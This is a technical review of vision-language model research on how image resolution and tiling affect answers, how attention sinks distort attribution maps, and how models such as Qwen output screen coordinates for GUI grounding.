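A change of configuration might destroy the detail needed to answer a question, or leave it intact but unused. Lin and colleagues collected 300 errors that disappeared when they changed only the configuration. They then went back to the configuration that caused each error and asked the model to read out the relevant part of the image, which they call guided reading. The prompts could describe the target or its location but never gave the answer. The model transcribed the target completely in 178 cases (59.3%).

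This is a generous standard, because the model received help that the original question didn't provide. The result still shows that the visual tokens contained the answer in more than half of the cases. In the others, the detail may have been lost, or the prompts may have failed to elicit it.

An attention knockout experiment on LLaVA-NeXT-7B tested whether the model used the target when answering. It blocked the text tokens from attending to the target's visual tokens in every layer of the language model. The control blocked the same number of other visual tokens in the same view. The table shows the effects after subtracting the control.

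| Effect of blocking the target | Configuration that gave the correct answer | Configuration that gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question: answer changes | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Guided reading: transcription fails | 71.8% | 74.4% |

Most answers depended on the target under the correct configuration and far fewer did under the incorrect one, but guided reading depended on the target about equally in both. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of cases, but it was probably 39, because all four percentages are whole multiples of 1/39.

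They also measured how far blocking lowered the probability of the text that the model had originally produced. Let d be the average drop in log-probability per token, again after subtracting the control. With G and B for the configurations that gave good and bad answers, and Q and R for the original question and guided reading, they calculated

J = (d_GQ − d_BQ) − (d_GR − d_BR).

A positive J means that the configuration changes the model's dependence on the target more when the model answers the question than when it is instructed to read. J was 0.451 over the whole output and 1.596 over the key words, the latter corresponding to a factor of about five in probability. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

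Lin and colleagues conclude that a configuration change can weaken a model's use of information that remains readable. The guided reading results support the claim that the information is still readable. The claim about weaker use needs more caution, because a wrong answer often comes from the wrong part of the image. If the model gives the number on another player's shirt, blocking the correct shirt will change little. The knockout confirms that many wrong answers did not come from the target, but it doesn't explain why a different tiling led the model to use another part of the image.

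Lin and colleagues also don't say whether they blocked the target in both the thumbnail and the tiles. If they blocked only one copy, the model's reliance on the other copy could explain part of the difference.

This causal evidence comes from LLaVA-NeXT, a tiled model, and doesn't establish the same effect in Qwen. Qwen3-VL can also answer wrongly about something it can read, and it contributed 41 of the 178 readable errors. But Lin and colleagues did not block the target's tokens in Qwen3-VL, which has neither tile borders nor a thumbnail that could produce the effect. They chose LLaVA-NeXT because its visual tokens can be matched to image regions. Qwen's tokens can be matched too once the grid width is known, so the experiment could be repeated there.

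Most of the readable errors could also be corrected. Asking the model to check its answer corrected 18.5% of them. Pointing to the target and having the model read before answering raised the total to 82.6%, and using annotations to select the relevant part of the model's own transcription raised it to 97.2%. An error counts as corrected if any of several attempts succeeded, so these totals don't measure the accuracy of one practical method.

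### Why padding and enlarging differ

Larger changes in image size may also cause errors through attention dilution. Attention weights add up to one, so additional tokens can take attention away from the target.

Suppose an attention head chooses among n visual tokens, k of which show the target. Each target token has an attention score higher than that of every other token by a, measured before the scores are turned into weights. Leaving text tokens aside, the target's share of attention is

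share = k eᵃ / (k eᵃ + n − k).

In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, the squares shown to the Qwen models cover 2×2 tokens on a 12×12 grid. If a = 3, each token of an object this size gets about 20 times the weight of a token outside it, and the four together get 36% of the attention. The table shows what happens when the image's width and height double.

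| Image | Target tokens | All tokens | Advantage a | Target's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 144 | 3 | 36% |
| Padded with a border | 4 | 576 | 3 | 12% |
| Padded, border tokens score 2 lower than other background | 4 | 576 | 3 | 29% |
| Enlarged | 16 | 576 | 3 | 36% |
| Enlarged, weaker match | 16 | 576 | 2 | 17% |

Padding adds tokens that compete with the target for attention, but no target tokens. The target's advantage would have to rise from 3 to 4.4 to restore its original share. Enlarging multiplies target and background tokens by the same factor, so the share stays at 36%. Extra tokens therefore dilute attention to the target under padding, but not necessarily under enlargement.

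The last row shows how enlargement can still cause harm. Each token covers a smaller part of the object, perhaps a piece of a letter instead of the whole letter, and may match the question less well. A larger input can instead improve the match when the original file contains detail that a smaller input would have blurred. The third row matters for experiments with white borders, because a head that gives blank areas low scores loses much less attention to them.

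In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested both kinds of change on ten models, using 1,000 questions from five benchmarks. They enlarged images by interpolation, which adds pixels but no detail, or placed them unchanged on a larger white canvas. They extended some canvases in only one direction, producing long strips. The largest images were six times the original scale.

They distinguish three causes of failure. First, an image may exceed the model's token limit, so the software shrinks it and loses detail. Second, the patch boundaries may fall in different places, or each patch may contain an unfamiliar amount of detail. Third, attention may spread over uninformative tokens. They illustrate the third cause with attention maps of Qwen2-VL-2B in which padding spreads attention over blank areas. But they selected images for which the model's answer had changed from right to wrong,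 so the maps show that this spreading can accompany an error, not how often it causes one.

Their main measure is roughly the average share of initially correct answers that stay correct as the image grows. The table shows this percentage for six of the models, with padded images in the centre of the canvas.

| Model | Padded in one direction | Padded in both | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78.6 | 85.0 | 85.1 |
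| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 86.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 56.9 | 71.9 | 77.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.3 | 67.3 | 75.1 |
| Pixtral-12B | 52.1 | 70.7 | 89.0 |

Padding in one direction adds fewer tokens than padding in both, yet it did more damage in five of these six models. Schild and de Melo conclude that unfamiliar positions in long strips do more harm than dilution. The result shows that token count predicts the damage poorly, but it doesn't isolate position encoding, because a long strip can also change the tiling or cause the image to be shrunk more. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap between the two kinds of padding is only 1.2 points.

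Pixtral handles enlarged images well but strips badly. Qwen3-VL-8B also uses native dynamic resolution, yet it handles strips well and loses almost a third of its correct answers when images are enlarged. This loss grows with model size within the Qwen3-VL family, where the 2B version kept 83.6% of its correct answers and the 4B version kept 77.5%. Schild and de Melo suspect that Qwen3-VL-8B has adapted too closely to a narrow range of detail per token.

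LLaVA-1.5's results give an idea of how much of these losses comes from general instability. Its input size is fixed, so an enlarged image reaches the encoder with almost the same pixels as the original and produces the same number of tokens. Yet the model kept only 75.1% of its correct answers when images were enlarged. Many of its original correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since its original accuracy was only 35.2%. Losses in the other models may likewise come partly from guesses and slight resampling rather than from the larger grid.

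Guessing also makes it harder to interpret how often wrong answers become correct. Between 29% and 49% of initially wrong answers did so after a change in the image, which Schild and de Melo take as a sign that unsuitable tokenization caused many of the errors. But on a yes-or-no question, any change to a wrong answer makes it correct, and on a four-option question, switching at random to another option does so a third of the time.

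In a control that fits the arithmetic well, they replaced everything irrelevant to the question in high-resolution images with white. All the models they tested improved, although the images stayed the same size. Competing content therefore seems to hurt performance more than blank tokens do.

### Removing the competing tokens

If dilution is the main problem, deleting the other visual tokens should help. *Look at Where You Think* (Wang, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested this by deleting tokens after the encoder had processed the whole image, so the remaining tokens kept any context the encoder had already added to them. On 499 synthetic scenes with small objects, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose by 16.8 points when it received only the tokens inside the box around the relevant object. Giving it the full image twice, which doubles both the target tokens and the competing ones, changed accuracy by at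 most 1.8 points.

The result was different on V*, a benchmark about small objects in large, real photographs, where the same model lost 9.9 points when it received only the tokens in the box. Averaged over V* and a second benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 60.7% with only these tokens, 60.1% with the full image, and 38.0% with an equal number of other tokens. The target's tokens were thus nearly sufficient, but removing thousands of competing tokens barely improved the score.

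Deletion also removes useful surroundings, which could hide a benefit from reduced competition. Removing them lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.3 points on V* but raised it by 4.5 on the second benchmark, whose questions often concern several objects. Dilution may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in photographs, but we can't estimate how much from the large gain on synthetic scenes.

Wang and colleagues also tested dilution by text, in which the text tokens Qwen3.5-4B adds as it reasons compete with the image for attention. They raised the attention scores of all visual tokens in four important heads by just enough to offset the growing number of text tokens. Accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.1% without the change. Increasing attention to the whole image evidently didn't direct more attention to the right part of it.

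### When resolution makes little difference

Higher resolution helps on average when the images contain fine detail. Zhao and colleagues tested the Qwen models with between 37 and about 15,000 visual tokens per image. At the median exponent in their formula, 0.17, doubling the number of tokens reduces the part of the error that depends on resolution by about 11%. But the formula assumes that this part of the error always shrinks as the number of tokens increases, so it can't represent a model that gets worse beyond a certain image size.

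Results on individual questions varied much more than the average did. When Zhao and colleagues followed each question across all image and language model sizes, 30.7% of the records stayed below 20% accuracy. Between the settings that used the least and the most compute, the probability of the correct answer rose noticeably in 32.1% of these records and fell in 27.8%. Model size and token count changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the falls came from additional tokens.

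Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *VLM4VLA* that image resolution had almost no effect on how well Qwen2.5-VL controlled a simulated robot arm. They trained the model with input images of 224, 512 or 768 pixels a side, which give 64, 324 and 729 visual tokens under Qwen's rounding rule. The table shows how many of five consecutive tasks the robot completed on average.

| Model | 224 pixels | 512 pixels | 768 pixels |
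|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, encoder trained | 3.856 | 3.832 | 3.836 |
| 3B, encoder frozen | 2.855 | 2.749 | 2.715 |
| 7B, encoder trained | 4.057 | 4.062 | 3.998 |
| 7B, encoder frozen | 2.823 | 2.746 | 2.693 |

When the encoder was trained with the rest of the model, using eleven times as many tokens made almost no difference. Changing the learning rate alone shifted the results by up to 0.07, as much as any difference between image sizes in these rows. With the encoder frozen, performance fell slightly as the images grew.

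This is good evidence that a larger grid need not harm a model trained on it. It doesn't contradict the boundary results, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model for each size, while Lin and colleagues changed the configuration of models that were already trained. The robot tasks may also depend on objects large enough to recognize at 224 pixels, in which case finer detail would add little.

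In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at several image resolutions without retraining it. They placed a picture that matched a caption among eight others in a 3×3 collage and asked the model whether any picture matched. At 840×840 pixels, accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 84.2% depending on the matching picture's position. The pattern of better and worse positions stayed largely the same at other resolutions. At lower resolutions, the model did even worse at positions far from the text, although there were fewer tokens between those positions and the text.

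Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens. The result also suggests that some spatial behaviour persists when the token grid changes. However, the test is narrow because every collage contained the matching picture. The correct answer was always "yes", so the differences between positions could partly reflect the model's tendency to answer "yes".

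### The missing experiment in Qwen

A limited search found no study that locates attention heads or probes position in one Qwen model at several resolutions. The closest mechanistic evidence comes from a small comparison by Schild and de Melo, who placed the same content at different locations on a background and recorded the internal vectors of Qwen2-VL-2B. Differences due to location remained readable in the encoder but appeared only in late layers of the language model. They did not test which heads caused these differences or whether the layers where they appeared changed with resolution.

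Researchers often hold image size constant to remove a variable from their experiments. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026), a study of attention heads in four VLMs, fixes every image at 448×448 pixels so that input size doesn't distort the comparison between models. The Qwen tests with three coloured squares likewise used a single 12×12 grid. These experiments leave open whether the heads and layers they identify would be the same on a 24×24 grid.

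To test this, researchers could give a Qwen model three versions of the same image: the original on a 12×12 grid, a padded version on a 24×24 grid and an enlarged version on a 24×24 grid. The two larger versions have the same number of tokens and range of position indices, but the target covers four times as many tokens in the enlarged one. For each version, researchers could train a position probe at every layer and rank the heads by how much disabling them harms localization. If the highest-ranked heads changed in both larger versions, grid size would be the likely cause. If they changed only in the enlarged version, the cause would more likely be the target's size in tokens or the amount of detail in each token.

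## Attention sinks and attribution maps when the number of tokens changes

Researchers often use an attention map to see which parts of an image a VLM used for its answer. Some of the brightest spots, however, are attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention whatever the question is. The map also depends on how many tokens cover an object, so two models that rely on the object equally can produce very different maps.

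### Sinks in LLaVA-1.5

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that a few visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B receive much attention regardless of which word the model is processing. For example, the same tokens received high attention for both "knife" and "cup", although they came from parts of the image that showed neither. Their vectors have extreme values in two of 4,096 components, numbers 1415 and 2533. The start-of-text token, a known attention sink in language models, has extreme values in the same two components.

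This gave them a detection rule. For a token with vector x of length D and a set S of sink components, they compute

φ(x) = max over d in S of |x[d]| / √((1/D) Σᵢ x[i]²),

and count the token as a sink if φ is at least 20. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this means that a single component accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length.

When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random visual tokens lowered it considerably. On Pascal VOC photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens.

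They then took 60% of the attention that a head gives to sinks and divided it among the other visual tokens, in proportion to what each already received. They did this only in heads that give the image at least a fifth of their attention and direct most of that to tokens other than sinks. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on GQA from 62.0 to 63.5 and on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench from 56.8 to 57.6. Qwen2-VL-7B's CV-Bench score rose by only 0.1.

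Applying the method to every head reduced all scores to zero. The method also takes attention away from sinks in the text, so this result doesn't show that the model needs its visual sinks.

### Sink components belong to the language model

In *Mind the Spike* (2026), Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues examined 25 VLMs and found that the threshold of 20 works poorly as a general rule. In 21 of the models, it selected 83–100% of the visual tokens. They prefer an older criterion, which compares a token's largest sink component with the median magnitude over all tokens and components in the layer. They call it a spike when the ratio is at least 1,000 and the component's value is at least 100.

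*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten models, defines sinks by attention instead. A sink is a visual token outside the target object that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were divided equally among the visual tokens. In the table, the spike rates come from Ngnawé and colleagues, who used COCO photographs. The figures for attention held by sinks come from Zhang and colleagues, who used V*, a benchmark of small objects in large photographs. The last column is for the layer where sinks are strongest, excluding the first quarter of the layers.

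| Model | Image handling | Sink components | Images with a spike | Image attention held by sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | fixed grid | 1415, 2533 | 0% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | native | 458, 2570 | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | native | 458, 2570 | 0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | native | 3094, 4675 | 52.0% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | native | 4 | 75.3% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | native | 2276 | 12.7% | 66% |
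| InternVL3-8B | tiles | – | – | 2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | tiles | 2276 | 61.7% | 24% |
| Pixtral-12B | native | 3357, 3448 | 99.7% | 76% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have different encoders and handle image size differently, but they share sink component 2276 because both use the language model Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-VL-4B uses a smaller language model, and its sink component is number 4. Pretraining on text determines these components, and training on images does not change them. A script written for LLaVA-1.5 would therefore check the wrong two components in a Qwen model. To find the right ones, a researcher can run the model on plain text and look for components with extreme values in the first token's vector.

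Image handling doesn't predict which models have strong sinks. Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B both use native dynamic resolution, but only Qwen3-VL-4B produced spikes. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an encoder but have different language models, and sinks hold 2% of the attention in the first and 24% in the second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a VLM has sinks depends largely on its language model. This is plausible, although the two InternVL models also differ in their training.

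Three VLMs built on the same language model, Qwen3-8B, had spikes in 12.7%, 61.7% and 100% of images, so the language model alone does not determine how often sinks appear. The 0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B depends on the cutoff, because its largest ratio was 877. Kang and colleagues could therefore be right that this model has extreme values, even though none passed the stricter test.

### Encoder sinks are different tokens

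Vision encoders also have sinks, which are the register tokens with unusually long vectors. Removing these tokens barely affected bounding boxes in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compared encoder sinks with language-model sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The paper counted a token as an encoder sink if its vector in CLIP's last layer was longer than 75, and identified language-model sinks with Kang and colleagues' rule.

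The encoder's sinks and the language model's sinks were different tokens. The language model gives the encoder's sinks little attention, and in its second layer its own sinks take on the direction of the start-of-text token. Removing either group at the input gave an average benchmark score of 52.7 or 52.8, compared with 52.7 for the full model.

*To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues, by contrast, that encoder sinks passed on to the language model are crucial. The disagreement may come from the tasks. Most of Fan and colleagues' benchmarks use questions about objects, text or locations, while in the earlier captioning experiment on LLaVA-1.5, such tokens helped the model describe the overall scene.

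Fan and colleagues also found that sinks hardly vary between images. They averaged the encoder sinks within each image, and these averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99 across images, where 1 means the same direction. For language-model sinks, the similarity was above 0.95, even before the language model's first layer. They infer that the model learns to reserve a small, consistent set of visual tokens as sinks.

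### Whether sinks stay the same on a varying grid

These similarity figures come from a model whose encoder always receives a 24×24 grid. If the grid size varied, sinks could still have nearly the same vector wherever they occur. They could also stay in the same position if every grid has that position, such as a corner.

Fan and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL for the large groups of near-identical tokens they had seen in LLaVA-1.5, and found none. They suggest that newer encoders produce less repetitive tokens. Variable resolution probably doesn't explain the difference, because InternVL3's encoder, like LLaVA-1.5's, receives squares of one fixed size. The search is little evidence for or against language-model sinks in these models, because a handful of sinks per image would not form a large group.

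The position of a sink is unstable in some models. Ngnawé and colleagues applied six kinds of corruption to images, including noise and changes in brightness. Among images that had a spike both before and after corruption, the spike moved to another token in 85–100% of cases in Qwen3-VL-4B, 8B and 32B, but in only 2–20% in Pixtral. Zhang and colleagues also found that Pixtral has a single sink at a fixed place in the grid. Sinks can therefore be either stable or unstable in models with native dynamic resolution.

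Spikes tend to form on tokens that have little in common with the rest of the image. Ngnawé and colleagues ranked the visual tokens entering the language model by how far each one extends in the average direction of all the others. In all but one model, which had only five images with spikes, the lowest tenth contained the spike in 43–97% of such images, depending on the model. Padding an image changes that average, so it could move a sink even if the photograph's own tokens stayed the same.

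The number of tokens may also affect whether sinks appear at all. In Qwen3-VL-8B, only 12.7% of COCO photographs produced a spike, but V* photographs had 3.9 sinks on average. A typical 640×480-pixel COCO photograph takes 300 visual tokens in this model, and a V* photograph takes about 3,300. These results come from two studies that used different images, prompts and definitions, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues report results similar to those on V* for images with about 12,400 tokens, which suggests that the number of tokens matters less once it is large.

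The clearest evidence that image size can change sinks comes from Google's Gemma 4. In most of its layers, each token can attend only to a window of nearby tokens. If an image has many tokens, the text's sink falls outside the question's window, and a few visual tokens act as sinks instead. Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window. Between a third and a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text, and attention on the strongest visual token fell by at least two thirds.

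Gemma 4's visual sinks also pass on vectors of ordinary size, and suppressing the sinks changes the model's output. The finding that a model doesn't need its visual sinks therefore doesn't apply to Gemma 4.

### One object covers between one and twelve tokens

A 56×56-pixel object in an 896×896-pixel image covers 1/256 of the image's area in every model, but the number of tokens it covers varies between models. The table also gives the average number of tokens the object touches when placed at random, which is (s + 1)² for an object s tokens wide and high. In the last column, the object receives 20% of the total attribution in every model, spread evenly over its area.

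| Model | Tokens by area | Tokens touched on average | Score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.25 | 6.25 | 8.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 4 | 9 | 5.0% |
| InternVL-3.5 | 4 in tiles, 1 in thumbnail | 9 and 4 | 4.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 9 in tiles, 2.25 in thumbnail | 16 and 6.25 | 1.8% |
| Pixtral | 12.25 | 20.25 | 1.6% |

The peak in Gemma 3 is twelve times as high as in Pixtral, although both models give the object the same total score. On heat maps with a common colour scale, Gemma 3 would seem to focus sharply on the object and Pixtral to ignore it. Real scores would be spread less evenly, but token size would still affect the height of the peak.

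The same problem affects overlap scores. Suppose a researcher counts how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens lie on the object. If the object lines up with the grid, a perfect map scores 1 out of 10 in Gemma 3, while in Pixtral it can score 10 out of 10. Taking a fixed percentage of the tokens is fairer. The top 1% is about three tokens in Gemma 3 and 31 in Pixtral, so the object can fill roughly a third of the selection in either model.

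A pointing score measures how often the highest-scoring token lies on the object. If any token that touches the object counts as a hit, a random guess succeeds 1.6% of the time in Gemma 3 and 0.6% in Pixtral, so coarse grids score higher by chance. The removal experiments on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 also counted every token an object touched, which makes small objects look larger on coarse grids.

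### How sinks create false peaks

Now suppose one background token is a sink that holds 10% of the attribution. In Gemma 3, the object's token has 20% and remains the peak. In the other five models, no token of the object reaches 10%, so the sink becomes the peak. The finer grids therefore turn a hit into a miss, even though the object's total attribution is the same.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by removing sinks from the map. They had found that the key vector of a visual sink points in nearly the same direction as that of the text sink. In a test on 20 images, they gave eight random visual tokens the text sink's key, and these tokens received 91–97% of the attention on the image.

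To suppress a sink, they change its key k only along this direction:

k ← k − (k · u − m)u,

where u is a vector of length 1 along the text sink's key and m is the median of k · u over all visual tokens. The sink keeps its content but loses its unusual attraction. The table shows the effect in the four models with strong sinks, apart from Gemma 4.

| Model | Largest share held by one token | Top token lies on the target |
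|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25% → 4% | 0% → 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24% → 5% | 0% → 41% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% → 5% | 0% → 72% |
| Pixtral-12B | 57% → 2% | 0% → 16% |

The target boxes cover 0.3–0.4% of the tokens, about the same share as the 56-pixel object above, so even Pixtral's 16% is far above chance. But the targets gained no attention; the attention freed from the visual sinks went to the text's sink instead. Accuracy changed by at most three points. A pointing score can therefore rise from 0% to 72% with almost no change in the model's behavior.

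In some models, choosing another layer avoids most of the false peaks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, sinks appear about halfway through the language model, and at the best layer the top token of the unedited map was on the target in 80% of images. In Pixtral, the top token of the unedited map was not on the target in any image, whichever layer was used.

False peaks can also lead a system to enlarge the wrong part of an image. Zhang and colleagues used attention maps from middle layers to choose a region to enlarge when the model became uncertain. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen region missed the target 78% of the time with the unedited map and 10% of the time with the edited one.

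They also moved the freed attention to other visual tokens instead of letting it return to the text, which raised attention on the target by up to 2.6 times but left accuracy unchanged. Kang and colleagues report gains in other models and with selected heads, so both results may be right.

### How a second copy splits the score

Suppose the thumbnail and tile copies of the 56-pixel object in LLaVA-NeXT each receive 10% of the attribution. Each thumbnail token then scores 4.4% and each tile token 1.1%, so the thumbnail looks four times as important even though both copies contribute equally. A map of only the tile grid leaves out half of the object's attribution.

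The split between thumbnail and tiles also depends on the attribution method. When LLaVA-NeXT's tile tokens have taken in information from the thumbnail, an attention map from the question attributes that information to the tiles, while gradients at the language model's input can attribute it to the thumbnail.

Deletion has a different problem, because the model can still use one copy of the object when the other is removed. In the InternVL-3.5 removal results for classification, the losses from removing each copy separately add up to only a third of the loss from removing both together. A map made by deleting single copies would therefore understate the object's importance by two thirds.

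One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a part's effect over every order in which the parts could be removed. With two copies, there are only two orders. Removing the thumbnail tokens lowers the score by 9.5 points if the tile tokens are still there and by 43.5 if the tile tokens are already gone, an average of 26.5. The average for the tile tokens is 23.6, and the two values add up to the 50.1 points lost when both are removed. For bounding boxes, the same calculation gives 44.0 points for the thumbnail and 17.3 for the tiles.

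### Making maps comparable

A fair comparison of attribution maps with different token counts starts by converting token scores into scores per unit of image area. The conversion spreads each token's score over the pixels that token covers, leaving out padding, and adds the scores from the thumbnail and the tiles. The maps can then be averaged over the same coarse cells, such as Gemma 3's 16×16 grid, but the conversion does not recover detail that a coarse grid lacked.

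For a single object, a useful measure is its share of the total score divided by its share of the image area. In the example, this is 0.20 × 256 ≈ 51 in all six models. Tokens on the object's edge should count only for the part the object covers. Zhang and colleagues use a similar scale when they compare a token's attention with what it would get if attention were spread equally over all tokens.

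Measuring attention in multiples of an equal share per token suits objects, which cover more tokens on a larger grid. But it exaggerates sinks on larger grids, because a sink often occupies one token whatever the grid size. A sink with 10% of the attention has 26 times an equal share in Gemma 3 and 314 times in Pixtral. Zhang and colleagues' cutoff of 100 times an equal share is 39% of the attention on a 256-token image but only 3% on a 3,300-token image. Ngnawé and colleagues instead require a sink to hold at least 30% of the attention, whatever the number of tokens. A comparison of sinks across resolutions should report both the percentage of attention and the multiple of an equal share.

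Sinks also need to be handled before the map is normalized, because a token with half of the attention halves every other score. One way to find them without knowing their components is to ask a second, generic question about the same image. Zhang and colleagues found that the set of sinks stayed almost the same when the question changed this way, so tokens that are bright for both questions are probably sinks. An object that is prominent for any question could also be bright both times, so it is worth checking the suspected tokens by removing them.

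Even without sinks, an equal share is an imperfect baseline. Fan and colleagues found that about 30% of the visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 are nearly identical, receive little attention and can be removed without loss. The remaining tokens therefore get more than an equal share, whatever the question. Comparing an object's score with its score under a generic question corrects for this as well.

Normalizing attention within the image also hides how much the image receives overall. In the full-attention models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the text's attention sink alone received 49–77% of the question's attention. An object with 20% of the attention on the image may therefore have only a few percent of the total, so comparisons should include both figures.

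A limited search found only one direct comparison of maps across these model families, by Zhang and colleagues, and it covers only attention maps. The search found no study that compares gradient-based maps or pointing scores across the three ways of handling image size, or that measures sinks separately in the thumbnail and the tiles.

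## Coordinates as output: how a model turns an internal position into numbers

A VLM that operates software has to give a button's location in a form another program can use, usually two numbers. Researchers call this task GUI (graphical user interface) grounding. A model can find the right button and still write the wrong numbers. Its position indices count visual tokens, while the answer has to be in pixels or fractions of the image. How hard the conversion is depends on the output format and how preprocessing resizes the image.

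### One point in five formats

One example is the point 1,500 pixels from the left edge and 300 from the top of a 1920×1080 screenshot. Qwen2.5-VL's preprocessing resizes the screenshot to 1932×1092 pixels so that each side is a multiple of 28, which gives a token grid of 69 columns and 39 rows.

| Format | Answer |
|---|---|
| Decimals from 0 to 1 | (0.781, 0.278) |
| Integers from 0 to 1000 | (781, 278) |
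| Pixels of the resized image | (1509, 303) |
| Dedicated coordinate tokens from 0 to 999 | 780 and 278 |
| Pointing to a visual token | column 53, row 10 |

In the first three formats, the model writes coordinates as ordinary text. *PhysMoE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes eight to ten tokens per point, including punctuation. Dedicated tokens are extra vocabulary entries, one for each coordinate value, so a point takes two tokens.

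GUI-Actor, which *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* uses for comparison, avoids numbers altogether by pointing, which means selecting the visual patches that show the target. This is less precise than giving coordinates on the 0–1000 scale, which has steps of 1.9 pixels across and 1.1 down. In the example, the centre of the selected token is 11 pixels left of the target point and 9 above it, so a click there would miss a 16-pixel icon.

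Qwen's developers have changed coordinate format twice. Qwen2-VL uses the 0–1000 scale, Qwen2.5-VL uses pixels, and Qwen3-VL uses the 0–1000 scale again. *SCREENHAYSTACK* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls Qwen3-VL's format "norm1000". The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* lists "normalized grounding" among the upgrades to the model's training data.

### What a token limit changes

Suppose a user caps the image at 1,280 visual tokens. The software then shrinks the screenshot to 1316×728 pixels.

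| | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Token grid, columns × rows | 69×39 | 47×26 |
| Token that contains the point | column 53, row 10 | column 36, row 7 |
| Offset inside that token | 0.91, 0.83 | 0.72, 0.22 |
| Answer in pixels | (1509, 303) | (1028, 202) |
| Answer on the 0–1000 scale | (781, 278) | (781, 278) |

Let c be the token's column, u the point's offset inside the token as a fraction of its width, and C the number of columns. The horizontal answer is

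28(c + u) in pixels, and 1000(c + u)/C on the 0–1000 scale.

M-RoPE's width index can supply c, although it barely rotates queries and keys in Qwen2.5-VL. The model has to get u from the content of the token's vector, because no index supplies it.

The pixel format needs the same multiplication for every image, but its range of values grows with the screen. A model trained only on images up to 1,932 pixels wide has never had to write a horizontal coordinate of 3,500. The 0–1000 scale keeps the range fixed, but the model has to divide by C. For this screenshot, it could get C from M-RoPE, because the first text token after the image comes 69 positions after the image's starting index. That distance always depends on the longer side, so the model can't use it to work out that the grid has 39 rows.

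Qwen3-VL also gets position information from a table that its encoder stretches to fit each image, so a patch 78% of the way across receives roughly the same vector at any image size. That vector encodes position as a fraction of the image's size, which suits the 0–1000 scale. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder uses only rotary embedding, which encodes distances in patches and so suits pixel coordinates. The match may be a coincidence, but it would make each model's coordinate format easier for it to learn.

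### RULER: reference marks with position indices

*Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping* gives the model reference marks to copy from, called RULER tokens, which come before the image in the sequence. Each RULER token contains a pixel value and shares its position index with the visual tokens that start at that pixel. By default, every eighth visual token has a mark, so the values in the example are 0, 224, 448 and so on up to 1,792.

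For the horizontal coordinate, the model can find the last mark at or before column 53, which is column 48, copy its value of 1,344, and add 165 to get 1,509. For the vertical coordinate, it can copy 224 from the mark at position 8 and add 79 to get 303. The amount to add is never more than 224 pixels, however large the screen. The same marks work for both axes because visual tokens are square in pixels. On the 0–1000 scale that Qwen3-VL uses, a token in this screenshot is 14.5 units wide and 25.6 high, so each axis would need its own set of marks.

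The researchers trained four models from scratch with LLaVA-NeXT's tiling, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the marks. All the training screenshots for the task came from websites. The table shows the percentage of predicted points that fell inside the target's box.

| Model | ScreenSpot | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, one-dimensional RoPE | 80.5 | 83.1 | 26.8 |
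| From scratch, M-RoPE | 82.5 | 84.0 | 29.2 |
| From scratch, interleaved M-RoPE | 83.0 | 84.5 | 29.4 |
| From scratch, interleaved M-RoPE and RULER | 83.3 | 85.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.8 | 88.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL and RULER | 87.7 | 89.0 | 37.2 |

Moving from one-dimensional to two-dimensional indices helped more than interleaving, which added at most half a point. RULER then added between 0.3 and 2.7 points. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 31.1% to 37.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but 31.1% is the score of a different model, UGround-V1-7B. The like-for-like gain is 2.6 points.

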